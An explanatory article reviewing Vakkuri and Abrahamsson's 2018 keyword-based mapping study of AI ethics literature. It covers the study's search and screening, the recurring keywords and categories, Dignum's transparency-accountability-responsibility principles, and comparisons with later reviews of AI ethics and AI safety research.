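# Vakkuri and Abrahamsson's 2018 review of the key concepts of AI ethics

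## What the study asked and how it was carried out

AI ethics is the part of applied ethics that covers how people should design and use artificial intelligence, and whether machines could have duties or rights. In early 2018 the field had no settled vocabulary. In *The Key Concepts of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Vakkuri and Abrahamsson (2018) counted author keywords, the subject labels researchers give their own papers, to find out which terms researchers were using. They kept 83 journal articles from 1,062 search results and found 37 keywords that appeared in at least two of them.

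Both authors worked at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. Ville Vakkuri has a master's degree in theology with a major in social ethics and later earned a doctorate in information systems, according to his profile at the University of Vaasa, where he is now a postdoctoral researcher. Pekka Abrahamsson had a background in research on agile methods, which are ways of developing software in short cycles with frequent feedback. His Tampere University profile lists a professorship in information systems science and software engineering at Jyväskylä from 2017 to 2022, and a 2014 study of software start-ups that was of the same type as this one.

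Vakkuri and Abrahamsson published the six-page paper in the proceedings of the IEEE International Conference on Engineering, Technology and Innovation (ICE/ITMC), held in Stuttgart from 17 to 20 June 2018. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv that September. It is the first of five articles in Vakkuri's doctoral dissertation (2022) on AI ethics in software development.

### The problem as the authors saw it

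Vakkuri and Abrahamsson started from the practical question of how developers should build ethics into their systems. They cited biased algorithms in social media, the decisions of self-driving cars and the social effects of automated shipping as signs that system development was no longer purely technical. A German federal ministry and the engineering association IEEE had already taken up the subject. Academics had discussed it for decades, but they had focused mostly on what AI might one day be able to do, and their work had seldom connected with that of software developers.

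Researchers had not agreed on a name for the field. "Machine ethics", the study of whether and how people can make machines behave ethically or reason about ethics, came closest, but they disputed whether it covered the newer branches. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson knew of only a handful of comprehensive books. Paula Boddington's *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) dealt mainly with professional ethics, *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017) dealt mainly with AI that has a body, and *Machine Ethics* (2011) predated the discussion they wanted to describe. Daniel Zeng had proposed "six hot topics" in 2015. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson found such broad headings unclear, possibly incomplete and out of balance with the discussion as a whole, and doubted that his list had a scientific basis. The call for papers of the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, held in 2018, listed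 twelve topics.

Other surveys of the field from about that time reached a similar conclusion. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry whose references run to 2019, describes AI ethics as a very young field with few well-established issues and no authoritative overviews. Vainio-Pekka, Agbese and colleagues (2023), a team that included Vakkuri and Abrahamsson, still found no common framework or conceptualisation across AI ethics and explainable AI, the research that aims to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people.

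The remedy that Vakkuri and Abrahamsson proposed in 2018 was "philosophical conceptualization", in which philosophers and engineers would work out shared definitions of the key concepts to serve as a framework for practice. Those concepts first had to be identified, and the keyword count was meant as a first step towards that. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson assumed that developers neglected ethics because they lacked shared concepts. The study contains no data from developers, so it does not test this assumption or rule out other reasons, such as lack of time.

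### A mapping study built on keywords

Vakkuri and Abrahamsson carried out a systematic mapping study, a structured survey that sorts and counts the published research in an area without weighing each paper's findings. They combined two sets of guidelines. The older set, Kitchenham's *Guidelines for performing Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2007), recommends a mapping study when a topic is very broad or little evidence is likely to exist. It mainly covers a more demanding procedure, the systematic literature review, in which researchers gather all the available evidence on one specific question, assess its quality and work out what it shows overall.

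Two examples from software engineering show how a review differs from a mapping study. Kitchenham uses the example of a review of whether a company can predict the effort its projects will take from other companies' data. Petersen, Feldt and colleagues report in *Systematic Mapping Studies in Software Engineering* (2008) that the reviewers narrowed 1,344 possibly relevant papers to 10 and compared their results in detail. Petersen's team did a mapping study of how the products in a software family vary, to find out which areas the literature addressed and how many articles covered each. They did not grade the articles for quality, and they point out that a map cannot identify the best practices in a field because mappers do not read the papers closely enough.

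Petersen and colleagues divide the work into five steps: set the questions, search, screen the results, find keywords in the abstracts, and sort the papers into categories built from those keywords. In the fourth step, the reviewers read each abstract and pick out words that describe the paper's contribution. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson skipped this reading and used the papers' existing keywords as their data. This saved labour and kept their own judgement out of the labels. It also meant that the labels came from 83 papers in a field that, by the study's own account, had no shared vocabulary.

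Their main question was which author keywords academic papers used in the current discussion of AI ethics. They divided it into four:

1. Which author keywords do the papers use?
2. Which of these recur, and in what pattern?
3. How can one classify them?
4. How do they compare with the concepts that the academic literature on AI ethics has proposed?

Counting is enough to answer the first two questions. The third requires judging which words belong together. For the fourth, Vakkuri and Abrahamsson compared their list with overviews such as Boddington's book and *Robot Ethics 2.0*.

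Vakkuri and Abrahamsson called the study preliminary because they had not completed the full mapping process. In particular, they did not use PICO, a scheme for building search terms from four elements (population, intervention, comparison and outcome). In the review of effort prediction, the population was software or web projects, the intervention was a prediction model based on other companies' data, the comparison was a model based on the company's own data, and the outcome was the accuracy of the prediction. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson argued that AI ethics lacked the shared concepts needed to fill in such a scheme, so they first had to learn which keywords were relevant. A later team could then use those keywords for a full mapping study.

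Vakkuri and Abrahamsson probably lost little by leaving out PICO. The scheme comes from medicine, where the typical question is about the effect of a treatment, and a philosophical paper on the moral status of robots has no treatment or control group. Petersen and colleagues used only population and intervention in their own map because they wanted it to be broad. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson also combined two sets of guidelines. The newer set, *Guidelines for conducting systematic mapping studies in software engineering* (Petersen, Vakkalanka and Kuzniarz, 2015), reports that many mapping studies combined guidelines because these differed in what they recommended.

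### The search of 11 March 2018

Vakkuri and Abrahamsson built their search from the two central terms of their question, artificial intelligence and ethics. They ran it on five databases, which they chose for their breadth across disciplines and support for advanced queries.

| Database | Where the search looked | Results |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE Xplore | Author keywords | 15 |
| ACM Digital Library | Author keywords | 27 |
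| Scopus | Keywords | 320 |
| Web of Science | Topic | 83 |
| ProQuest | Subject headings | 617 |
| Total | | 1,062 |

Web of Science and ProQuest offered no way to search by author keyword alone, so the authors fell back on the topic and subject fields there. Those two databases supplied 700 of the 1,062 results. About two thirds of the raw material therefore came from searches that did not look specifically at the labels the study was about, although the authors later dropped any paper whose own keywords they could not obtain. The two engineering and computing libraries, IEEE Xplore and ACM, contributed 42 results between them, or 4 percent. Only the Scopus search included the abbreviation "AI"; the other four used the full phrase. (That Web of Science returned 83 results and that 83 papers survived the screening is a coincidence.)

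The paper gives the date and exact search string for each database. Kitchenham asks for such details so that readers can judge how complete a search was, but concedes that searches of digital libraries are almost impossible to repeat.

### From 1,062 results to 83 papers

To be included, a paper had to be a scholarly journal article in English, published in 2012 or later, about ethics and AI or related technologies. Its full text and author keywords also had to be available. The databases' own filters removed 474 results by document type, source type and language. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson exported the remaining 588 to a reference manager and did the rest of the screening by hand.

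| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Document type (database filter) | 365 | 697 |
| Source type (database filter) | 96 | 601 |
| Not in English (database filter) | 13 | 588 |
| Duplicate | 148 | 440 |
| Published before 2012 | 237 | 203 |
| Not a scholarly journal article | 76 | 127 |
| Not in English | 1 | 126 |
| No full text available | 27 | 99 |
| No author keywords available | 16 | 83 |

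The filters removed items mostly because they were not journal articles, a rule that would also have excluded Vakkuri and Abrahamsson's own conference paper. They removed another 76 items by hand under the same rule, including popular articles that the filters had missed.

Vakkuri and Abrahamsson excluded 43 of the 126 papers that had met the other conditions, about a third, because they could not get the full text or the keywords. Requiring the full text is a little odd, since the study went on to analyse only keywords.

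Vakkuri and Abrahamsson say that they read the abstracts to decide whether each paper was really about ethics and AI, but they give no figure for papers that failed this check. The published table has no line for it, and the reasons listed there already account for all 979 removals. Either every paper passed, or they counted the failures under another heading. They do not say how many people screened the papers or how often the screeners disagreed, so a reader cannot tell how far the final 83 depended on individual judgement.

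Excluding papers published before 2012 removed 237 of the 440 distinct papers that had passed the database filters, more than any other step of the manual screening. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson chose 2012 because of an experiment at Google that year, in which engineers trained a large neural network on 16,000 processor cores and clearly improved on the best previous results in a standard image classification test. In their view, such breakthroughs, together with cheap computing power and big data, had turned the ethics of AI from speculation about the future into a question about systems in use. The year is easy to defend as a date for the change in the technology, but they offer no separate evidence that the ethical discussion changed at the same time, and they present it as the starting point only "in the context of this study". The count therefore covers about six years of journal writing,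 up to March 2018.

### Weaknesses the authors admit

Vakkuri and Abrahamsson write that their method "has several weaknesses", which they attribute to looking only at keywords. They had combined their two guidelines to identify both primary studies and keywords, but they identified no primary studies, so by their own account they achieved only half of their aim. Kitchenham defines a primary study as an empirical investigation of a specific research question, and a mapping study as a broad review of such investigations, meant to find out what evidence exists. Taipalus (2023), in *Systematic Mapping Study in Information Systems Research*, similarly defines a mapping study as an overview of a subject as primary studies report it. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson's 83 papers are a sample of journal writing about AI and ethics, and the study does not separate papers that report evidence from those that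 argue a position.

Vakkuri and Abrahamsson also did not analyse how the papers define the concepts behind the keywords. If five papers carry the label "responsibility", a reader cannot tell from the count whether the word refers to a duty of engineers, the legal liability of a company or a property of the machine. This is a considerable gap, because the project had set out to identify, define and compare concepts, and the authors left defining them to later research. They argued that their approach let them cover a wide, loosely defined field that had no list of keywords yet, and they offered theirs as search terms for later mapping studies.

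## The concepts that recurred in the 83 papers

The 83 papers carried 324 different keywords, and 37 of these appeared in at least two papers. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson left "artificial intelligence" and "ethics" off the list because they had searched for those terms, so their frequency showed nothing new. These were the most common of the rest:

| Number of papers | Keywords |
|---|---|
| 16 | Machine ethics |
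| 11 | Robotics |
| 7 | Robots |
| 5 each | Roboethics, autonomy, responsibility |
| 4 each | Artificial agents, robot ethics |

Another 11 keywords appeared in three papers each, and the other 18, nearly half of the list, appeared in only two, the minimum for inclusion. Any of these would have dropped out if Vakkuri and Abrahamsson had excluded one of the two papers it appeared in. That could easily have happened, given how many papers they had already lost for lack of a full text or keywords.

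The review lists the reference numbers of the papers that used each recurring keyword. These lists include only 63 of the 83 papers. The other 20 shared no keyword with any other paper apart from the search terms. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson took the variety of wording as a sign that the field's shared terms were immature. They may be right, but they did not compare AI ethics with another field, and a settled field would probably have many one-off keywords too, because researchers also pick keywords to show what is particular to their own paper.

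Vakkuri and Abrahamsson were surprised that no branch of AI, such as machine learning or natural language processing, appeared on the list. They suggested that researchers might discuss the ethics of each branch under its own name, where a search for "artificial intelligence" would not find it. They also noted the absence of topics such as the effect on the workforce. But a topic could be present in the papers without being named on the list. For example, the sample includes *Technological Unemployment and Human Disenhancement* (2015), which the list gives only under "information technology" and "machine intelligence".

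### Machine ethics, robot ethics and AI ethics

AI ethics is the name for the whole field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into questions about AI systems as objects (tools that people make and use) and questions about AI systems as subjects (what ethics the systems themselves should follow). The first group includes privacy, manipulation and employment, and the second includes machine ethics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, robot ethics is about how people design, build and use robots.

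One of the 83 papers, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018), describes Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and assesses the risk of a heart attack from the caller's breathing and speech. It gives the result to the operator, who decides what to do. Someone working on AI ethics might ask whether operators come to rely on Corti too much. A machine ethicist would be more interested in whether engineers could build a system that weighed the moral considerations itself. Robot ethics would apply if the machine had a body, like the hospital robots that lift and bathe patients.

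Machine ethicists have tried several ways of building such systems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one from 2006 by Marcello Guarini, who trained a neural network on ethical dilemmas with known answers so that it could solve new ones. Another, called MoralDM, weighs consequences but gives them less weight when a "sacred value" is at stake.

Definitions of machine ethics vary. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define it as the study of giving machines ethical reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes the question of whether intelligent machines should have moral and legal rights. Two researchers who use the keyword could therefore be working on quite different problems.

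Papers that shared a keyword could also be on opposite sides. van Wynsberghe and Robbins chose "machine ethics" as a keyword for a paper that argues against building artificial moral agents, which are robots that can reason about moral questions without direct human input at the time. Machine ethicists had argued that such robots were inevitable because robots were moving into hospitals and armies. van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that a machine can work in a life-and-death setting without having a moral role, as Corti does. Machine ethicists had also argued that moral reasoning would stop robots from hurting people. van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that preventing such harm is a matter of safety, as with the guards on lawn mowers and the sensors on lift doors. They concluded that commercial development of artificial moral agents should stop until machine ethicists had given good reasons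 for building them.

Poulsen (2019) and several other machine ethicists replied that not all of them held the reasons being criticized, but they agreed that artificial moral agents were well worth studying scientifically. Another reply, *Making moral machines*, concludes that there are strong reasons to keep developing such agents responsibly. The count of 16 papers under "machine ethics" therefore measures how often researchers used the term, not how many supported the idea.

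### Moral agency and moral patiency

A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it. A moral patient is something others can wrong, because they owe it moral concern. Most adults are both. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention a therapy dog in a home for the elderly. Its trainers make sure it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics, so it is not a moral agent. Most people would still think it wrong to mistreat the dog, which makes it a moral patient.

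Whether a machine can act morally and whether it deserves moral protection are separate questions. A robot might follow moral rules very well yet have no welfare to harm, while a machine that could suffer might deserve protection even if it had no grasp of right and wrong. In practice, people tend to link the two questions. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out, people may think that a machine capable of moral reasoning has earned some rights.

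"Moral agency" and "moral patiency" each appear in three papers. Two papers carry both keywords, including David Gunkel's introduction to a 2014 special issue on machines as moral agents and patients. The counts probably understate the interest in both ideas. *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014), for example, appears under "moral status" and "AI ethics" rather than "moral patiency". "Moral status" means much the same as patiency, and the two keywords together cover five papers. "Moral agency" and "artificial moral agents" together cover six.

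### Autonomy of persons and of machines

A person's autonomy is the ability to make choices for reasons of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word in this sense when it warns that companies can use personal data to manipulate people in ways that undermine their autonomous choice. A machine's autonomy usually means only that it can do a job without a human controlling each step. A self-driving car is autonomous in this sense even though its passenger decides where it goes.

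In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), one of the five papers with the keyword "autonomy", Johnson and Verdicchio argue that muddled use of the word leads people to credit machines with something like human autonomy, and that the resulting fears could hold back AI research.

Another of the five is *The Ethics of Robotic Caregivers* (2017). In a paper on that subject, the keyword "autonomy" could refer to a robot's ability to work unsupervised or to a patient's freedom to refuse its help.

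### How spelling changes the ranking

Vakkuri and Abrahamsson noticed that researchers used different words for the same thing, and gave "roboethics" and "robot ethics" as an example. They still counted each spelling separately. Their reference numbers make it possible to merge related keywords and count each paper once:

| Keywords merged | Highest single count | Different papers |
|---|---|---|
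| Robotics, robots | 11 | 16 |
| Roboethics, robot ethics | 5 | 9 |
| All four of these robot terms | 11 | 23 |
| Machine ethics, artificial morality, artificial moral agents | 16 | 18 |
| Self-driving cars, driverless cars, autonomous vehicle | 3 | 7 |

"Robotics" and "robots" together appear in 16 papers, as many as "machine ethics". Adding "roboethics" and "robot ethics" brings the robot group to 23, more than "machine ethics" and its closely related terms combined. Grouping the robot terms makes sense for finding out which machines the researchers were writing about, but not for finding out what they called their field, because robotics is a branch of engineering and roboethics is a branch of ethics.

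The three terms for self-driving cars mean nearly the same thing. None appears in more than three papers, but together they cover seven, as many as "robots". No paper uses more than one of them. Amitai Etzioni has one paper listed under "driverless cars" (2016) and another under "self-driving cars" (2017), so the wording could change even between papers by the same person. An eighth paper on the subject, *Irresponsibilities, Inequalities and Injustice for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), is listed only under "responsibility".

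The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines robots as physical machines that move, which includes self-driving cars. Adding self-driving cars to the four robot terms brings the total to 30 of the 83 papers, so more than a third of the sample had a keyword for robots or their ethics.

### The nine categories

Vakkuri and Abrahamsson sorted the keywords in four steps. They first grouped words that looked alike, such as in spelling, and then looked for words they assumed referred to the same concept. Third, they looked for "family resemblance", a philosopher's term for overlaps among things that don't all share a single feature. Finally, they compared how abstractly or specifically each word was used. They then named the groups.

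This table lists the 37 keywords by category. The last column is a recount of the papers in each category, based on the reference numbers. Many papers fall into more than one category.

| Category | Keywords | Different papers |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | AI ethics, machine ethics, information technology, virtue ethics, friendly AI | 23 |
| Robotics | Robotics, robots, roboethics, robot ethics, automation | 24 |
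| General philosophical and ethical | Moral agency, moral patiency, moral status, personhood, self, autonomy, autonomous agents, free will, trust, anthropocentrism | 20 |
| AI-specific philosophical and ethical | Artificial agents, artificial moral agents, artificial morality | 8 |
| Law and regulation | Regulation, rights, responsibility, human rights | 8 |
| Autonomous vehicle | Autonomous vehicle, driverless cars, self-driving cars | 7 |
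| AGI and AI risk | Artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, existential risk | 5 |
| Human cognition | Consciousness, machine intelligence, human-robot interaction | 7 |
| Technology-based | Value alignment | 3 |

The method works best in the car category. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson rightly grouped "driverless cars" with "autonomous vehicle" because they mean the same thing, even though they have no word in common.

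Other placements are harder to defend. "Machine intelligence" and "human-robot interaction" are both under human cognition, although both papers that list "human-robot interaction" as a keyword also list "robot ethics". "Machine ethics" and "artificial morality" mean nearly the same thing but are in different categories. "Information technology" is in the same category as "virtue ethics", an approach to ethics that starts from good character.

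The category table in the preprint also has 39 entries, although Vakkuri and Abrahamsson present it as a sorting of the 37 recurring keywords. The two entries not on the list of 37 are "sports ethics", under conceptual, and "intelligence", under human cognition. "Sports ethics" may come from *Will Robots Ever Play Sports?* (2016), a paper in the sample from the journal *Sport, Ethics and Philosophy*. If so, the table includes a keyword that occurred only once. The discrepancy is small and does not affect the counts.

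A bigger difficulty is in the second step, where Vakkuri and Abrahamsson had to assume which words referred to the same concept. They do not report whether more than one person did the sorting. Another team could reasonably sort the same 37 keywords into different categories, so the categories are less dependable than the counts.

### The keywords on advanced AI

Five of the keywords are about AI much more capable than the systems of 2018. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle many different complex tasks that require human-like intelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Friendly AI is AI that adopts human ethical standards, and value alignment means making an AI system's goals fit human values.

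Vakkuri and Abrahamsson divided these five keywords among three categories. They put "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" and "existential risk" under AGI and AI risk, "friendly AI" under conceptual, and "value alignment" alone under technology-based. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, refers readers interested in friendly AI to its discussion of the alignment problem. Some papers in the sample also combined keywords from different categories. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017) lists both "friendly AI" and "value alignment", and *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014) lists "friendly AI", "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk".

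The split makes the subject look smaller than it was. The category on AGI and AI risk covers five papers, but the five keywords on the subject have 13 mentions across eight papers. That is about a tenth of the sample, and one more paper than the terms for self-driving cars appear in. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) would be a ninth, but the list includes it only under "machine ethics".

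Eight papers are still very few, and they came from a fairly small circle. Two appeared in the 2014 volume of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* and two in the 2017 volume of *Informatica*. Kaj Sotala was an author of two of the three papers on existential risk. Different decisions by a few editors and authors could have doubled or halved the number of papers in the group.

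Vakkuri and Abrahamsson name "controlling AI" as one of the topics their list underrepresents, and the word "control" is not among the 37 keywords. Judging by their titles, some of these eight papers were almost entirely about controlling AI. One of them, *GOLEM* (2014), proposes a design for an AI system that could radically improve itself and still keep its original goals.

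## Transparency, accountability and responsibility in the count

Five of the 83 papers had "responsibility" as a keyword. "Transparency", "accountability" and "fairness" were not among the 37 recurring keywords. This is surprising because Vakkuri and Abrahamsson later interviewed software developers and based their questions on transparency, accountability and responsibility. They took these three concepts from Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher then at Delft University of Technology, who had grouped them in 2017 as the ART principles.

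### Dignum's three principles

Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, presented the principles as requirements for the design of AI systems:

- **Accountability:** people can derive the reasons for a decision from the algorithms and data the system used, including the moral values and social norms represented in it.
- **Responsibility:** a clear chain links the system's decision to its user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else whose actions contributed to it.
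- **Transparency:** people can inspect how the algorithms work, which data they use, where the data came from and how all this changes over time.

Later in the same paper, Dignum related accountability to answerability, blame and liability. She related responsibility to being in charge or being the cause of a success or failure. She thought the two usually went together, but gave exceptions. A machine-learning system that cannot explain its decision is still the cause of it, so in her terms the machine is responsible but not accountable. A system that chooses at random between two bad options is neither. Some chief executives have claimed to be accountable for business decisions but not responsible for possible fraud.

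Dignum has since changed the wording. In the version quoted in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), accountability is "the need to explain and justify one's decisions and actions" to the people a system deals with. Responsibility now centres on developers and organisations, who should build legal and moral values into AI at every stage of development. Readers who find the ART principles in a later paper therefore need to check which version it uses.

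### What Vakkuri's group changed in 2019

Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *AI Ethics in Industry*, turned the principles into a framework for interviewing developers. They kept Dignum's transparency of the system and added transparency of its development, which means knowing who made which decisions and why. Code documentation and audits help with this. They treated transparency as necessary for accountability and responsibility, because people who do not understand how a system works cannot find out why it failed or who should answer for it.

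For accountability they adopted Dignum's newer wording and added the question of who is liable. They described it as externally motivated, since the demand to explain or pay comes from other people or the law. In the interviews they looked for practical signs of it, such as developers preparing for misuse and unexpected events, handling errors and securing their data.

They changed responsibility the most. They rejected Dignum's chain because they did not consider it "actionable", and in *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019) they called it the least accurately defined part of the model. They drew instead on *Ethically Aligned Design*, the IEEE's guidelines for the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, and defined responsibility as an internally motivated attitude or moral obligation to act ethically. As a simple test, developers could ask whether they would be fine using their own system.

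The new definition is easier to ask developers about, but it describes a different concept. Most of what Dignum called responsibility, tracing an outcome back to the people who contributed to it, now comes under transparency of development and accountability. The two concepts still overlap, because the group's topics under responsibility included whom developers see as responsible for any harm the system causes, which is close to the chain they had rejected.

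### The three concepts in a car crash

Suppose that a self-driving car hits a pedestrian at night. Investigators would ask different questions under the two sets of definitions:

| Concept | Dignum, 2017 | Vakkuri's group, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Can we inspect the car's algorithms and the data behind them? | Can we also find out what the developers decided, who decided it and why? |
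| Accountability | Can we derive from the algorithms and data why the car did not brake? | Who must explain the crash to the victim's family and the authorities, and who is liable? |
| Responsibility | How did the passenger, owner, manufacturer and developers each contribute? | Did the developers feel obliged to make the car safe at night, and did they act on it? |

Suppose investigators learn from the car's records that it mistook the pedestrian for a shadow because its training data included few night scenes. They can learn this only if the system is transparent. Transparency of development lets them also learn, from meeting notes, that a manager approved the release although an engineer had warned about the missing data. The manufacturer is accountable because it has to explain what happened and pay compensation. The engineer who gave the warning showed responsibility in the 2019 sense,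 but may not be liable for anything.

Transparency, accountability and responsibility can each be present without the others. A car manufacturer might pay in full for the damage from a crash at night even if none of its employees had ever worried about night driving. A law could make it pay even if nobody understood why the car crashed, so transparency is needed more to explain a decision than to assign liability for it.

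Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) argued in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* that people should always be able to understand why an autonomous vehicle had an accident. They noted that full access to the program code may not be enough, because even the creators of a machine-learning system can find it too complex to follow.

### What the five responsibility papers were about

The five papers with the keyword "responsibility" seem to use it in several senses. Judging by their titles, *Artificial Intelligence and Robot Responsibilities* (2015) and *Artificial agents among us* (2017) are about what machines might be or what duties they might have, while *Robots: ethical by design* (2012) is about how people build them. Hin-Yan Liu wrote or co-wrote the other two, one on human rights and robotics and one on injustice and autonomous vehicles. Three of the five also have "rights"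 or "human rights" as a keyword.

None of this gives particular support to the meaning that the group chose a year later, a developer's own sense of obligation.

### How a paper can discuss a concept without adding to its count

Vakkuri and Abrahamsson wrote that bias, fairness, transparency and the control of AI were underrepresented on their list compared with Boddington's book and *Robot Ethics 2.0*. They did not comment on the absence of accountability.

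At least two papers in the sample were about the missing concepts. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (first author Andreas Theodorou, 2017) appears under the recurring keywords "robotics" and "roboethics". *Against the moral Turing test* (first author Thomas Arnold, 2016), whose subtitle begins with "accountable design", appears under "robot ethics", "artificial moral agents" and "human-robot interaction".

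If Theodorou's paper had "transparency" as a keyword, none of the other 82 papers did, because the list includes every keyword that occurred more than once. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson did not publish the more than 280 keywords that occurred only once, so readers cannot tell whether "transparency" and "accountability" were among them.

The count could also miss a concept if papers used different words for it. One paper might use the keyword "explainability", another "interpretability" and a third "algorithmic transparency". All three would be about understanding how a system reaches its decisions, but none of these keywords would appear on the list.

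### Likely causes of the gap

Vakkuri and Abrahamsson thought their search might have missed papers labelled with a branch of AI, such as machine learning, and recommended that later studies search for the branches too. It is a fairly strong inference that this is why transparency was missing, but they did not say so.

In four of the five databases, the search found a paper only if its labels covered both AI and ethics, so a paper labelled "machine learning" and "fairness" would not have qualified. There is some evidence that people who worked on the missing concepts preferred other words. For example, two documents in a later survey of ethics guidelines have titles that mention neither artificial intelligence nor ethics: the Association for Computing Machinery's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*, and *Principles for Accountable Algorithms*, from a group called Fairness,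 Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning.

The preference for journals is another likely cause, which Vakkuri and Abrahamsson did not discuss. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and the inclusion criteria ruled out conference papers. The two main conferences on AI ethics, one of which has fairness, accountability and transparency in its name, both began in 2018, so the search period could have included only their first meetings. The journal rule may have mattered less than the search terms, because the two engineering and computing databases returned few papers even before the authors applied it, though Scopus also covers conference papers.

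Fairness is probably absent partly because of timing. In *AI Ethics in Industry*, Vakkuri and colleagues recalled building their framework in late 2017, when the ART principles were the current topic and fairness was only emerging. Timing is a weaker explanation for transparency and accountability, which by the same account were already under discussion, although journal articles can take a long time to appear.

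Many ethics papers may also not have been about any particular technology. Heimo and Kimppa, in *Artificial Intelligence*, complain that many writers on AI ethics are so unclear about the kind of AI they mean that readers cannot tell whether the writers understand the subject. They want authors to describe the system and say whether it exists now or might exist in several decades. An author who discusses AI in general has no reason to add "machine learning" as a keyword, and less reason to discuss why a particular kind of system is hard to understand. Heimo and Kimppa did not examine the 83 papers, so this too is an inference.

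Nobody has repeated the search with one condition changed at a time to separate these causes. The obvious tests would be adding "machine learning" to the search terms or including conference papers.

### Reviews that counted principles

Researchers who read documents for their content got very different results. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of principles or guidelines for ethical AI, most often from private companies (19) and government agencies (18). They looked for ethical principles in the text and grouped related terms. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents.

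In *Ethics of AI*, Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021) systematically reviewed the research literature. They searched for phrases such as "AI ethics" and "machine learning ethics" combined with words such as "challenges" and "barriers", and found 811 studies. They cut these to 60 by title, abstract and keywords, then to 24 by reading the full texts, and added three from the reference lists. Transparency again came first, followed by privacy.

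| Review | What the authors counted | Transparency | Accountability | Responsibility | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vakkuri and Abrahamsson | Author keywords of 83 journal articles | Not recurring | Not recurring | 5 | Not recurring |
| Jobin and colleagues | Principles in 84 guidelines | 73 | 60, together with responsibility | 60, together with accountability | 68, together with justice |
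| Khan and colleagues | Principles in 27 research papers | 17 | 15 | 5 | 14 |

Some of the difference comes from grouping. Jobin and colleagues counted eight terms as transparency, including explainability, interpretability and disclosure. Eight papers that each used a different one of these as a keyword would have added nothing to the 2018 list. Khan and colleagues counted explainability separately, in eight papers, and still found transparency in 17. (Their table lists 18 papers beside that figure.)

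The kind of document also affects the count. People write guidelines to tell others how to build or use AI, so they have good reason to ask for transparency but little reason to discuss whether a robot could be a moral patient. Keywords help readers find a paper, and an author may discuss transparency for several pages without choosing it as a keyword.

The comparison with Khan's team is closer, because they also reviewed research, and 19 of their 27 papers came from journals. Transparency can therefore rank first in a sample made up mostly of journal articles. But Khan's team read the papers in full and searched almost three years later. None of the papers they reviewed dates from before 2018, and 19 are from 2020. It is therefore impossible to tell from their review how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from a change in the field. The review is also not entirely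 independent, since the 27 papers include work by Vakkuri's group.

Responsibility ranks low in Khan's review, appearing in the same number of papers as safety. Khan's team suggest that this may be because researchers associate it with accountability. Jobin's team merged the two and reported that the guidelines rarely defined either. The guidelines differed on whether developers, designers, institutions or industry were responsible, and on whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is. These words therefore had high counts even though people had not agreed on what they meant.

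### AI ethics and AI safety in recent mapping studies

More recent studies compare AI ethics with AI safety, which is research on preventing AI systems from causing accidents, pursuing unintended goals or escaping human control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 46 percent as purely ethics, 45 percent as purely safety and the rest as mixed. They describe fairness, accountability and transparency as priorities of the ethics community. By accountability they mean finding who is legally or institutionally responsible for harm, which is close to Dignum's original definition of responsibility.

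Their sample is almost the reverse of the 2018 one, since they used conference papers and left out journals. Safety also grew quickly within the period they studied, from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook ethics, which had 1,213 (*Whose Safety?*, 2026).

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, give a better idea of the topics. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from several kinds of source. One of them read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three detailed categories of risk and of remedy, which they then grouped under broader headings. About 95 percent of the papers engaged little with the other field. These are some of the shares they report for that large majority, with ethics and safety papers combined:

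| Category | Type | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Risk | 35% |
| Fairness, justice and inclusive design | Remedy | 30% |
| Robustness and adversarial resilience | Remedy | 20% |
| Transparency, explainability and interpretability | Remedy | 19% |
| Normative and moral reasoning | Remedy | 10% |

Discrimination and fairness have the highest shares here, although neither "bias" nor "fairness" was a recurring keyword in 2018. The choice of sources favours them, since more than half of the ethics papers came from the conference with fairness in its name. The discrimination category is also broader than its name suggests, as it includes how machines handle moral dilemmas and differences in morality between cultures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check these labels against a second person's judgement.

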